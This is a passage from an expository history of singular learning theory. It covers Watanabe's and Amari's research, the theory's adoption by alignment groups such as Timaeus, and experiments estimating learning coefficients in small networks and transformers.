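Watanabe had a higher standing in Japan. According to *sumio watanabe*, the curriculum vitae on his website, he studied physics in Tokyo and mathematics in Kyoto, then joined the company Ricoh as a researcher in 1987. He became a full professor in December 2001 and received the Ichimura Prize for Science in April 2006. The journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Singular Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2004) in a special issue on new theories of learning. His invited talk at a 2010 machine learning workshop in Tokyo, *Introduction and Recent Advance of Algebraic Geometry and Learning Theory*, aimed to explain the subject to students as simply as possible.

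Watanabe (2007) made his broadest claim in the title of a conference paper, *Almost All Learning Machines are Singular*. He called a learning machine singular if its Fisher information matrix is singular, and listed eight families of examples, from layered neural networks to stochastic context-free grammars, which assign probabilities to the sentences a grammar can produce. He presented the six-page paper at an IEEE symposium on the foundations of computational intelligence in Honolulu, not at NeurIPS or ICML.

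Watanabe and Amari had already shown that the regular formulas can fail close to a singularity as well as at one. A machine's singular parameters could therefore matter even if the true distribution did not lie at any of them.

The clearest contemporary statement about this neglect is in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* by Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006). They wrote that classical statisticians had "regarded as pathological" the models without a regular Fisher information matrix and had paid them little attention, even though such models are everywhere in engineering. They were complaining about the neglect of singular models in general, including their own work on them.

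### Gradient descent near singularities

Amari's group studied how singularities affect training. When a network is trained by gradient descent, the loss often stays almost constant for a long time and then suddenly falls. The group traced these plateaus to redundant hidden units.

Suppose the network v₁·tanh(w₁x) + v₂·tanh(w₂x) is trained on a target function that needs both hidden units. If w₁ = w₂, the two units act as one with output weight v₁ + v₂. Let w̄ and v̄ be the weights of the best single-unit network. Every setting with w₁ = w₂ = w̄ and v₁ + v₂ = v̄ computes the same function as that network, so these settings form a line of constant loss. The gradient is also zero along the whole line, because each unit's gradient is a multiple of the single-unit network's gradient, which is zero at its best weights.

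Fukumizu and Amari had calculated the second derivatives on this line in 2000. In some cases one stretch of the line attracts the weights from all sides, while on another stretch the loss falls in some direction away from the line. During training, the weights enter the attracting stretch and drift along the line, moved by the random noise of the examples, until they reach a point from which they can leave. A larger step size does not solve the problem, because weights that jump off the line may return to it.

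Amari and colleagues calculated the speed of this process in a simpler model. The data are normally distributed in three dimensions, with their mean on a cone at height ξ and angle θ around the axis. The apex, where ξ = 0, is the singularity because the angle has no effect there. Under gradient descent, ξ quickly approaches its best value for the current angle, while θ moves at a speed proportional to ξ. Suppose the cone's sides slope at 45 degrees and the true values are ξ = 1 and θ = 0. The best ξ for a given angle is then (1 + cos θ)/2. If θ is wrong by 150 degrees, the best ξ is 0.07, so θ moves at about a fifteenth of the speed it would have at ξ = 1.

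Their remedy was the natural gradient, which Amari had proposed in 1998. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This inverse does not exist at the singularity, but it is very large nearby and pushes the weights away. In the cone model it multiplies the speed of θ by 1/ξ², which is more than 200 at ξ = 0.07. In the group's simulation, which started at ξ = 1.5 with the angle wrong by 150 degrees, the loss had a clear plateau under ordinary gradient descent and none under the natural gradient.

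This research did not attract a large following either. *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, a follow-up by Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari, has 47 citations in one Scopus count.

### Why the two lines of work stayed apart

Amari's group knew Watanabe's theory well. In their 2006 review, they credited him with the first study of singularities in Bayesian inference and called his results remarkable. But they said they would not summarise his algebraic framework, and they concluded that it was premature to give a general theory of estimation, Bayesian inference and learning dynamics for singular models. Watanabe had published general theorems on the Bayesian part five years earlier.

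One reason appears in the review itself, whose authors say they are primarily interested in the dynamics of learning. Watanabe's theorems describe the posterior, which does not depend on the path training takes. A small λ means good parameters occupy a large volume, but it does not measure how long gradient descent needs to reach them.

The two groups also judged the Bayesian results differently. Amari and colleagues extended the cone to any number d of angles, which gives d + 1 parameters, and put the true distribution at the apex. They used random fields, the method Hartigan had applied to mixtures, instead of resolution of singularities. The table gives the results for 100 angles on a cone of the same shape. The maximum likelihood figure comes from their approximation for large d.

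| Method | Average generalization error, multiplied by n |
|---|---|
| Bayes, uniform prior on ξ | 0.5 |
| Maximum likelihood | about 29.5 |
| Bayes, Jeffreys' prior | 50.5 |

The two Bayesian values are the learning coefficients that Watanabe's rule gives for this model. K equals ξ²/2, so λ is 1/2 under a positive prior. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |ξ|^d, which raises λ to (d + 1)/2, the regular value. The agreement is good evidence for the theory because the second group reached the numbers by a different method.

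Amari and colleagues called the first result "rather surprising" because it implies that a Bayesian cannot overfit however many angles the model has. They attributed it to the prior. Since all parameters with ξ = 0 give the same distribution, a uniform prior on the parameters puts infinitely more density on that distribution than on its neighbours. They therefore warned readers to choose the prior with great care. Watanabe had found the same contrast in 2000 and saw it as a reason to use a positive prior for prediction.

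*Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) gave Amari's group a further reason to move on. It analysed the two-unit network as a small part of a larger one. When the best solution lies outside the singular regions, the error signals from the rest of the network remove the attracting stretch of the line. The paper concluded that singular regions are "no longer serious problems" in large networks, although training can still be slow near saddle points where the loss is almost flat. The result holds for smooth S-shaped units but not for ReLUs. The paper gives Watanabe's Bayesian theory one sentence, and its result concerns only whether training gets stuck, not his question of how much volume the good parameters occupy.

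### Other explanations

The reasons above come from researchers who knew the theory but worked on something else. Other explanations for its neglect are reconstructions and can be tested only against dates and results.

The most obvious explanation is the difficulty of the mathematics. On his introductory web page, Watanabe describes the way back from algebraic geometry to learning theory as "an extremely difficult journey" through zeta functions, Schwartz distributions and empirical processes. That must have deterred some readers, but he does not say that it caused the neglect, and it cannot explain Amari's choice. Amari had written an article with Ozeki on the differential and algebraic geometry of neural networks in 2001, a year before his paper with Watanabe. Deep learning theorists also took up other difficult mathematics when they could use it to answer their questions. Amari and colleagues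 cite 2014 work that used random matrix theory to argue that most critical points of a large network's loss are saddles, and 2015 work that used a model of disordered magnets to study local minima.

Watanabe's theorems assume that the data grow without limit while the model stays fixed, whereas modern networks often have more weights than training examples. This mismatch is another possible explanation for the lack of attention, but it cannot explain the first decade. Watanabe's own 2010 test used a network with 18 weights and 200 observations, and the criteria of Akaike and Schwarz were popular even though they rest on the same kind of limit.

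Theorists were also busy with other subjects. From the mid-1990s many of them studied support vector machines and other kernel methods, and bounded their errors using the margin, the distance between the data and the decision boundary. Around 2018 many turned to infinitely wide networks, which can behave like kernel methods during training. These subjects may also have given them less reason to study singularities, because the output of a kernel method is linear in its weights, and singularities such as the crossing lines of a·tanh(bx) do not arise there. The dates fit this explanation, but it is a guess about the motives of many people, and it describes where attention went more than it explains why.

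The gap between Bayesian averaging and ordinary training is a better-supported explanation. In the cone model with 100 angles, the best single parameter has an error about 59 times that of the Bayesian average. Practitioners trained one network by gradient descent, so they had no reason to expect the gain that Watanabe had proved. But gradient descent does not always find the maximum likelihood estimate, and a later critic of the theory wrote in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that many effects seen in Bayesian settings also occur under stochastic gradient descent, which few people could have known in 2005. Interest in Bayesian methods was not itself an obstacle, since the group's variational papers appeared in the leading venues.

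Theorists also had no value of the learning coefficient λ for any network that engineers used, so they could not compare it with a deep network's measured test error. Watanabe's group had exact values or bounds only for models such as mixtures and reduced-rank regression, and Watanabe had tested the numerical estimates from WBIC only on small models. When he spoke about layered networks at a deep learning conference in 2018, he discussed cross-validation and WAIC, neither of which requires the coefficient.

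## How the theory reached AI alignment researchers since 2020

Singular learning theory entered AI alignment research through a group of mathematicians in Melbourne who were comfortable with its algebraic geometry. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers intend. Daniel Murfet had worked at the University of Melbourne on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and some mathematical physics before he took up statistical learning theory, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Murfet told Filan (2024) in episode 31 of the podcast *AXRP* that his group had been looking at the theory for three or four years, which puts the start in 2020 or 2021.

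### The Melbourne group

Murfet ran the CGL Seminar with Will Troiani on logic, algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory. Its schedule gives no year, but the Thursday dates and the plans for lockdowns fit 2021. Most of the talks were on logic, and one planned talk was on smooth relaxations of Turing machines. Such a relaxation places programs in a continuous space, so one can search for a program the way one trains a neural network. In July Murfet gave his talk in metauni, an online learning community, where his Melbourne Deep Learning Group later held a weekly seminar.

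The group's students wrote several theses in these years, which Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, lists with their dates:

- Liam Carroll, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, October 2021;
- Tom Waring, *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, October 2021;
- Spencer Wong, *From Analytic to Algebraic: The Algebraic Geometry of Two Layer Neural Networks*, May 2022;
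- Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, October 2022.

Murfet also wrote *Deep learning is singular, and that's good* (2022) with the statistician Susan Wei and four others. The paper introduces the theory to deep learning researchers.

Carroll's thesis mattered most for what followed. Under Murfet's supervision, he sampled the posteriors of small ReLU networks and found both first-order phase transitions, where the slope of the free energy jumps, as when water freezes, and second-order ones, where the slope is continuous but its rate of change is not. Carroll explains in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* that he produced these transitions by varying the true distribution, whereas the later argument for safety relies on transitions that occur as the sample size n grows.

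### Forum posts and the Berkeley meeting

Jesse Hoogland brought the theory to a wider audience in January 2023 with an introduction on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers read. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam, had co-founded a health technology company, and had entered alignment research through MATS. The title of his introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, refers to a well-known puzzle. Classical statistics suggests that a network with very many weights should fit the noise in its training data and predict badly, but such networks often predict well.

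Carroll followed in June 2023 with a series of five posts based on his thesis, with Murfet as his chief editor and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (Carroll, 2023), he first used BIC to compare polynomials fitted to noisy data from a quadratic function, where a lower score is better. The quadratic scored 62.8, the straight line 63.1, the cubic 64.8 and the degree-15 polynomial 87.2. A statistician has to compare these as four separate models, because every parameter within one regular model has the same complexity. In a singular model, complexity can vary within one parameter space, and the posterior favours some regions over others through a similar trade-off between fit and complexity.

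A second attraction was the vocabulary of phase transitions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, had reported abrupt changes in several settings:

- Small language models form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.
- Toy models change how they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.
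- Some networks memorize their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

Carroll wrote that no agreed theory connected these findings and offered singular learning theory as a foundation for one. He said that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning and alignment were "still speculative".

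Applications may have drawn more interest than the mathematics, judging by votes on LessWrong. The four technical posts in Carroll's series have between 31 and 60 points, while two posts from later in 2023, on measuring complexity in trained networks and on stages in a toy model's training, have 93 and 92. Votes are weak evidence, since they also depend on a post's title and its author's reputation.

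Carroll timed his series for "SLT for Alignment", a meeting in Berkeley, California, in June and July 2023. The meeting produced more than 20 hours of recorded lectures, including one by Carroll on the phase transitions in his thesis. He had planned to end the series with a post on alignment, but it was replaced by a separate proposal for developmental interpretability, a research programme that Murfet had established.

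Planning for an organisation to pursue that programme also began in June. The organisation, Timaeus, was announced on 22 October 2023, with Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden in charge of operations and finances, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel in charge of strategy and outreach. Hoogland and van Wingerden had both studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, which may help explain why phase transitions were so prominent in the programme.

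Murfet's position in the first year is less clear. One version of the announcement names him as research director, but the Alignment Forum version states only that he established the agenda. The organisation's report four months later describes his university group as a collaborator. In early 2025 he left academia to direct research at Timaeus.

The founders wanted both to do research and to recruit scientists. They argued that AI safety had too few senior researchers, and that a theory with ties to mathematics, physics and biology could bring in established academics. By the end of 2023 they and their collaborators had held a workshop in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a week-long conference in Oxford that drew participants from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan.

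### The competition between regions

The argument for safety starts from Watanabe's phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps from one region of parameter space to another as n grows. For a region with lowest loss L and learning coefficient λ, the free energy is about

n·L + λ log n.

Suppose a simple region has λ = 2, a complex region has λ = 10, and the simple region's loss is higher by 0.01. Their free energies are equal when 0.01·n = 8 log n, near n = 7,100. The table omits the complex region's n·L term, which both free energies share.

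| Observations | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 69.1 |
| 5,000 | 67.0 | 85.2 |
| 7,100 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| 10,000 | 118.4 | 92.1 |

The posterior shifts quickly from the simple region to the complex one because the odds between them are the exponential of the difference between their free energies. At about 6,600 observations the simple region is 100 times as probable as the complex one, and by about 7,600 the reverse is true.

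The sample size at which the two free energies cross is much less certain than the sharpness of the crossing. The bounded terms that the formula omits could differ between the regions, and each unit of difference moves the crossing by about 110 observations. Sampling noise has a larger effect. If the complex region contains the true distribution, a loss difference of 0.01 implies that the gap between the free energies varies by about 12 from one data set to another, which moves the crossing by about 1,300 observations. Every data set of this kind would show a jump, but the n at which it occurs would vary.

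Murfet told Filan that such jumps are between regions with qualitatively different solutions. If the same holds when large networks are trained, a new capability or a harmful tendency might appear at a transition. Timaeus hoped that detecting, locating and understanding transitions would lead to evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. Tests of a finished model come after its behaviour has developed and may not reveal how that behaviour arose.

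The formula also suggests one way training can go wrong. Suppose two solutions have the same loss on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere, and the developers intended only the more complex one. The posterior then favours the simple one at every large n, by a margin that grows as more data of the same kind are added. With learning coefficients of 2 and 10 and a million observations, the free energies differ by about 110. Developers can reverse the preference by adding examples on which the simple solution fails. If these make its loss 0.01 higher than that of the intended solution, the intended solution has the lower free energy from about 7,100 observations. If the gap is 0.05, it does so from about 1,100. These figures assume that the new data leave both learning coefficients unchanged, which may not be true.

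One reader of Carroll's series doubted that the argument needed so much mathematics. A computer stores a network's weights as a finite string of bits, so one can count how many strings give each function. A random search is more likely to find a function that many strings compute, and simple functions tend to have many strings. This elementary argument gives a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. But the number of exact matches is fixed, whereas the volume that λ describes shrinks as data accumulate, so the theory predicts how the penalty for complexity grows. It also gives researchers a quantity they can try to estimate around a trained network's weights.

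### From data size to training time

Watanabe's theorems concern the posterior, not the path of gradient descent. Developmental interpretability therefore also assumes that training passes through stages like those of the posterior. In the interview, Murfet described an analogy between increasing the number of samples and training on cumulatively more examples, but said that moving from one to the other was "not a theoretically justified step" in a rigorous sense. By his account, researchers make the prediction by assuming that the two processes are similar, then check it by experiment.

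Several things stand in the way of a proof. The posterior gives weight to every region at once, however far apart they are, while gradient descent can only follow a path from its starting point, and there may be no such path to the region with the lowest free energy. The formula also assumes that each region's best parameter lies inside the region, as at a local minimum, so it does not directly apply to plateaus near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some direction. Murfet also pointed out that the theory leaves the smaller terms of the free energy undetermined, so a predicted transition might not occur even in a Bayesian system.

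Carroll had made the same reservation at the end of his argument that singular models generalize well. He wrote that he and his colleagues "postulate" that gradient descent and the posterior are in some sense equivalent, and cited *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, by Mingard and colleagues, as evidence. He called a formal account of the relationship a key open problem.

Using "phase transition" for two phenomena added to the confusion. In a comment on the founding announcement, a reader asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models, noting that an S-shaped loss curve does not show a transition in the physicist's sense. One of the group's researchers replied that there were two kinds. In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior jumps at a critical sample size n. In a dynamical phase transition, the weights are influenced for some time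 by one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) and then by another. The researcher agreed that the link between the two is not obvious.

The reply also proposed a test. Suppose training moves from a region A to a region B with lower loss. A corresponding Bayesian transition requires some n at which A and B have equal free energy. If λ is higher at B, such an n exists, because A's lower complexity outweighs its higher loss at small n but not at large n. If λ is lower at B, the formula gives B the lower free energy at every n, so there is no transition. Researchers can therefore estimate the local learning coefficient before and after a change in training and check whether it rises while the loss falls.

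*Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Carroll and Lau, 2023) applies this picture to a small network whose critical points are known, and interprets the network's stages of training as moves from one critical point to the next. A positive result on the test shows that a Bayesian transition between the same two regions is plausible, but not that this transition causes the change in training or that the two happen after a comparable number of examples. The researcher who proposed the test acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy size, but thought one could be reasonably confident that they exist.

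In its founding announcement, Timaeus wrote that the main weakness of its programme was uncertainty about how common transitions are in the training of neural networks and whether they make a good target for alignment, though they do occur. The programme would succeed if many of the important structures in networks form in transitions, and finding out whether they do was among its first priorities. The founders also acknowledged that a better theory of learning could speed up the development of more capable AI. They said they were seeking advice on this risk, and argued that scientists would become interested in alignment with or without their outreach.

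### How the aims changed

Four months later, in February 2024, Timaeus reported on two questions it had started with. The first was whether the theory's quantities are useful for deep learning at realistic scale, and the second was whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions. Experiments with networks of up to 100 million parameters had made it less uncertain about both. It also switched to the term "developmental stages", from biology, because some of the changes it had found in small transformers were not fast when measured in training steps. It no longer expected all structure to form in such stages, only enough to make the approach worthwhile.

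This was a weaker claim than the one in the founding announcement. The free energy comparison gives a sharp jump at a critical sample size n, while a slow stage in training is harder to distinguish from ordinary gradual change. The new claim is easier to support, but the theorem supports it less.

The same report described developmental interpretability as a first step and added two directions. The first, structural generalization, would study how a network's internal structure affects its predictions when the inputs change, with the hope of detecting when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal route. The second, the geometry of program synthesis, would study which algorithms training favours, and Timaeus hoped it would help explain goal-directed and power-seeking behaviour. This second direction goes back to the interests of the Melbourne seminar, and Waring had written his thesis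 on the subject in 2021.

Watanabe acknowledged this work in the abstract of his 2024 review for physicists, writing that researchers were now constructing a theoretical foundation for AI alignment based on algebraic learning theory. The remark is a significant endorsement from the theory's founder, but it describes a foundation still under construction. The theorems in the review concern posteriors, not the behaviour of systems trained by gradient descent.

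In its plans for 2025, Timaeus shifted its focus to how training data give rise to a model's behaviour. It aimed to link four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the course of training, and the algorithms inside the finished model. The role of the theory is clearest in the link between the data and the geometry, because the data determine the loss function and therefore where its singularities are and how large the learning coefficients are. Labenz used the same idea to introduce an interview with Hoogland and Murfet in *Embryology of AI*.

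The change of emphasis brought the programme closer to the work of AI companies, because developers shape their models largely by choosing the training data. In the example of the two solutions, the data influence the outcome through the loss gap, and a developer who knew both learning coefficients could calculate how much corrective data the intended solution needs. Nobody can yet do this for a large network. The links from the geometry of the loss to the course of training, and then to the finished model's algorithms, also depend on the conjecture about gradient descent. Timaeus nevertheless aimed to develop techniques that could affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models.

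By January 2026 Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, with Murfet as director of research. In June its leaders and researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, founded a larger non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and the founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden. The founders planned for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and the non-profit received a $160 million grant within weeks (Pirate Wires, July 2026).

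In *Sequent scale and automation*, Resolution's founders present singular learning theory as one bet among several. They write that the theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour most, but not the settings, meaning what that behaviour should be. For the settings they look to scalable oversight, which covers methods, such as debate between AI systems, that help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. In turn, they want learning theory to show which outcomes training reaches, because a method such as debate may have a safe outcome in theory that no practical training process can reach.

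They also hope to prove that some training protocols become safe as training time and data grow, under stated assumptions about the training process. They aim to improve the understanding of deep learning, which they consider an unfinished scientific project, but not to prove such guarantees for neural networks themselves. They write that all their bets could fail.

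## Experiments on neural networks since 2020

The largest model in Watanabe's own tests had 72 weights. Since 2020, experimenters have used networks of 21 to 100 million parameters. Researchers can calculate the learning coefficient exactly for only a few of these networks, and the tests on those few are the strongest evidence.

### First tests on small networks

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) began with a network of two inputs, five ReLU hidden units and one output, which has 21 parameters. The true functions needed three, four or five of the hidden units. With 1,000 observations, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior at five inverse temperatures β, then plotted the average total loss against 1/β. The slope of the fitted line estimates λ, using the same relation that underlies WBIC. Because the loss of a ReLU network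 is not analytic, they repeated the test with SiLU units, a smooth approximation to ReLUs.

| Units the true function needs | Estimate of λ, ReLU | Estimate of λ, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 |

A regular model with 21 parameters has λ = 10.5. Murfet and colleagues concluded that the effective number of parameters is tiny and that it rises with the complexity of the true function. But the rise from three units to five is only about 0.03, and most of the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.03.

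The absolute values of the λ estimates are also doubtful. When the true function needs all five units, each unit switches on along its own line in the input square. The output then changes to first order in 16 independent directions of parameter space, so K is quadratic in those directions and λ should be 8. Murfet and colleagues gave the same figure for a quadratic loss, but took their much lower estimate as evidence that the loss is not quadratic.

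More likely, the sampler was measuring a different function. If all five units are off across the whole input square, only the constant added to the output matters, and λ is exactly 1/2. At the inverse temperature used, about 0.1, fitting the true function instead of a constant gains only a few units of log-likelihood, too little to offset the narrow range of weights that fit it under a prior with standard deviation 50. The posterior therefore probably stayed in the simplest region, as expected for small samples when regions compete.

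Murfet and colleagues also compared ways of predicting, on networks with three inputs and three outputs. They trained each network, froze everything except the last two layers (18 weights) and averaged the predictions over the posterior of those weights. They then fitted the generalization error to C/n. For their deepest network with a ReLU between the last two layers, C was:

- 0.84 when they sampled the last two layers;
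- 1.47 when they sampled only the last layer;
- 1.98 for the single trained parameter;
- about 1,400 for a Laplace approximation in the last layer, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution.

The Laplace approximation in the last two layers failed because the matrix of second derivatives was degenerate. These results agree with the theory's claim that Bayesian averaging beats a single parameter in singular models. But sampling only the last layer often beat sampling both, which Murfet and colleagues had not expected. They suggested that the sampler had trouble with the more singular posterior. When the model could not represent the true function, the C/n law explained at most 28% of the variation for the deeper networks.

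### How to estimate the local learning coefficient

In 2020 Murfet and colleagues wrote that no procedure existed for estimating λ in modern deep networks. Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Murfet and Wei introduced one in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is defined at a local minimum w* of the average loss. It is the exponent in the volume law that defines λ, applied only to a ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss. When the multiplicity is 1, halving an already small tolerance for the excess loss means that one needs λ(w*) more bits to specify the parameters within it.

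A smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves λ(w*) unchanged, but it can change measures of flatness based on second derivatives. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the second derivatives but not the output.

The estimator adapts WBIC to the neighbourhood of w*:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take many small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, scaled by n/log n, with a pull back towards w* of strength γ and random noise.
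3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by n/log n.

In symbols,

estimate of λ(w*) = (n/log n) · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)].

The noisy steps use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a standard method, to approximately sample the distribution proportional to exp(−n·Lₙ(w)/log n − ½γ|w − w*|²). As in WBIC, the average total excess loss at this temperature is about λ log n. With a million observations, n/log n is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72 for λ.

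The pull towards w* keeps the sampler from wandering into other regions, but it also affects the result. Suppose the loss rises like ½hw² in some direction. The sampled distribution in that direction has variance 1/(nh/log n + γ), and the direction contributes

½ · (nh/log n) / (nh/log n + γ)

to the estimate. A direction with strong curvature h contributes the correct value of 1/2. A direction with curvature far below γ·log n/n contributes almost nothing, although the exact coefficient counts it in full. The estimate is therefore a count at a particular scale, and γ helps to set that scale. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which used the estimator to follow small transformers as they learned to sort lists, describes the compromise. The sampled region must be large enough to capture the volume around the minimum but must exclude nearby minima.

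Lau and his co-authors showed that the localized WBIC matches the leading terms of a free energy that includes the pull toward w*. They conjecture that this free energy has the same coefficient as that of the ball around w*, under conditions on γ that nobody has worked out, so they could not prove that their method estimates λ(w*).

### Checks against known coefficients

Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks made a large-scale test possible. Lau and his co-authors generated 545 random linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters, up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. For each they drew a true parameter, produced 100,000 or a million synthetic observations, and ran the sampler for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, discarding the first 90%. The estimates followed the exact coefficients closely across all sizes. They remained accurate when the sampler started from a minimum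 found by gradient descent instead of the true parameter.

This is the strongest confirmation of the estimator, because the test covered five orders of magnitude and an error in the method could have shown up anywhere in that range. It still has limits. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient over all best parameters, whereas the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them, and the paper acknowledges that the two might differ. The true function was always in the model, so the finite-variance condition held automatically. Linear networks also have polynomial losses, unlike networks with tanh units or ReLUs.

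Tuning the sampler was laborious. Larger networks needed smaller steps and therefore more of them, and some runs diverged. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small or too few for the sampler to settle, and too high if the steps are too large. For linear networks, the experimenters used exact answers to guide their general recommendations, but for other networks they have to rely on signs such as a loss that has stopped rising. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* also notes the lack of reference values. Its algorithm computes the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables in a bounded number of steps, which could provide more test cases, though only very small ones.

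Two smaller checks concerned the sampler. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD's estimates agreed with those of a slower method that uses the whole data set at each step, for sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. The estimate also stayed constant when the experimenters rescaled two adjacent ReLU layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, though they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling.

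### Networks without a known coefficient

Lau and his co-authors then applied the estimator to networks for which no exact value is known. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum produced a lower estimated coefficient and higher test accuracy, averaged over five runs. Most of these networks had reached a training loss of about zero, so training loss did not distinguish them. The result fits the theory's link between a low λ and good prediction. But the theorem concerns Bayesian averages, and the experiment varied the training method, which can affect the coefficient and the accuracy independently.

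For a network with 1.9 million weights trained on handwritten digits, estimates of the learning coefficient λ were around 1,000. With 60,000 training examples, this means that the sampled networks had an average loss about 0.18 higher per example than the trained one. The sampler was therefore exploring networks that fit clearly worse, whereas λ is defined in the limit where differences in loss go to zero. The figure of 1,000 is probably also too low, because the runs were too short for the sampler to spread fully in the flatter directions. Each run had 400 steps, but with γ, the strength of the pull toward the trained weights, set to 100, the pull alone takes about 2,000 steps to act at the step size used.

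These numbers apply to one sample size and one sampler setting. Watanabe wrote in his 2024 review that even a huge sample in deep learning is far from the infinite limit. Comparisons between networks measured the same way are safer than the absolute values.

### The toy model of superposition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the competition between regions on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so it has 18 parameters. Each input has a single active feature.

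Every feature corresponds to a vector in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons formed by these vectors are critical points of the loss. The network represents all six features in the hexagon and only five in the pentagon.

| Arrangement | Local learning coefficient | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Each coefficient is half the number of effective parameters. Rotating all the vectors together does not change the model's output, so the hexagon has 17 effective parameters out of 18, and λ = 17/2. In the pentagon, the ignored feature's vector and bias can also vary freely, which removes three more parameters and lowers λ by 3/2, to 7.

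The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon for small samples and the hexagon for large ones. Chen and colleagues predicted that the switch would happen at about 600 observations. They drew samples from the posterior for ten data sets at each sample size and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700.

This directly confirms a Bayesian phase transition inside a single neural network, with coefficients that the researchers had derived beforehand. But the bounded terms matter a great deal at this sample size. With only the terms n·L and λ log n, and log loss equal to half the squared error, the crossing would be near 1,000 observations. Below about 400 observations, Chen and colleagues could not reliably classify the samples. The test also leaves out the harder part of the theory, because the best parameters form smooth sets near both polygons, so one can find the coefficients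 without resolving any singularity.

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started most of the illustrated runs near a high-loss arrangement of four vectors so that the runs would pass through several critical points. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values matching the known critical points, and then dropped. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated coefficient jumped up, a pattern they called "opposing staircases".

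The transitions in the posterior and in training did not coincide. Chen and colleagues never saw the clearest transition in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon, during gradient descent. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, though not every transition in the posterior has one in training. The transitions they saw in training fit the hypothesis, with two possible exceptions where the analysis was inconclusive. The estimator gave negative values at the most singular points, so they relied on the order of the estimates rather than their size.

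The evidence from training is therefore a correlation between falling loss and rising complexity. Researchers had found similar sequences in linear networks, using other measures of complexity. Whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is still a central open problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians that calls the problem "Opposing staircases".

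### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the estimator throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context, meaning that it had to infer a new linear function from the example pairs in each input.

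They plotted the estimated coefficient against the logarithm of training time, smoothed the curve, and treated each plateau as a boundary between stages. They looked for changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure only after setting these boundaries.

| Stage of the language model | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | Which word fragment (token) tends to follow which |
| 2 | Common longer sequences of tokens |
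| 3 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 4 | Induction heads |
| 5 | No major new structure; training converges |

The regression model first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and in its last two stages specialized in the kind of data it had trained on. Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds. Statistics based on the second derivatives of the loss did not show clear boundaries between the regression model's stages.

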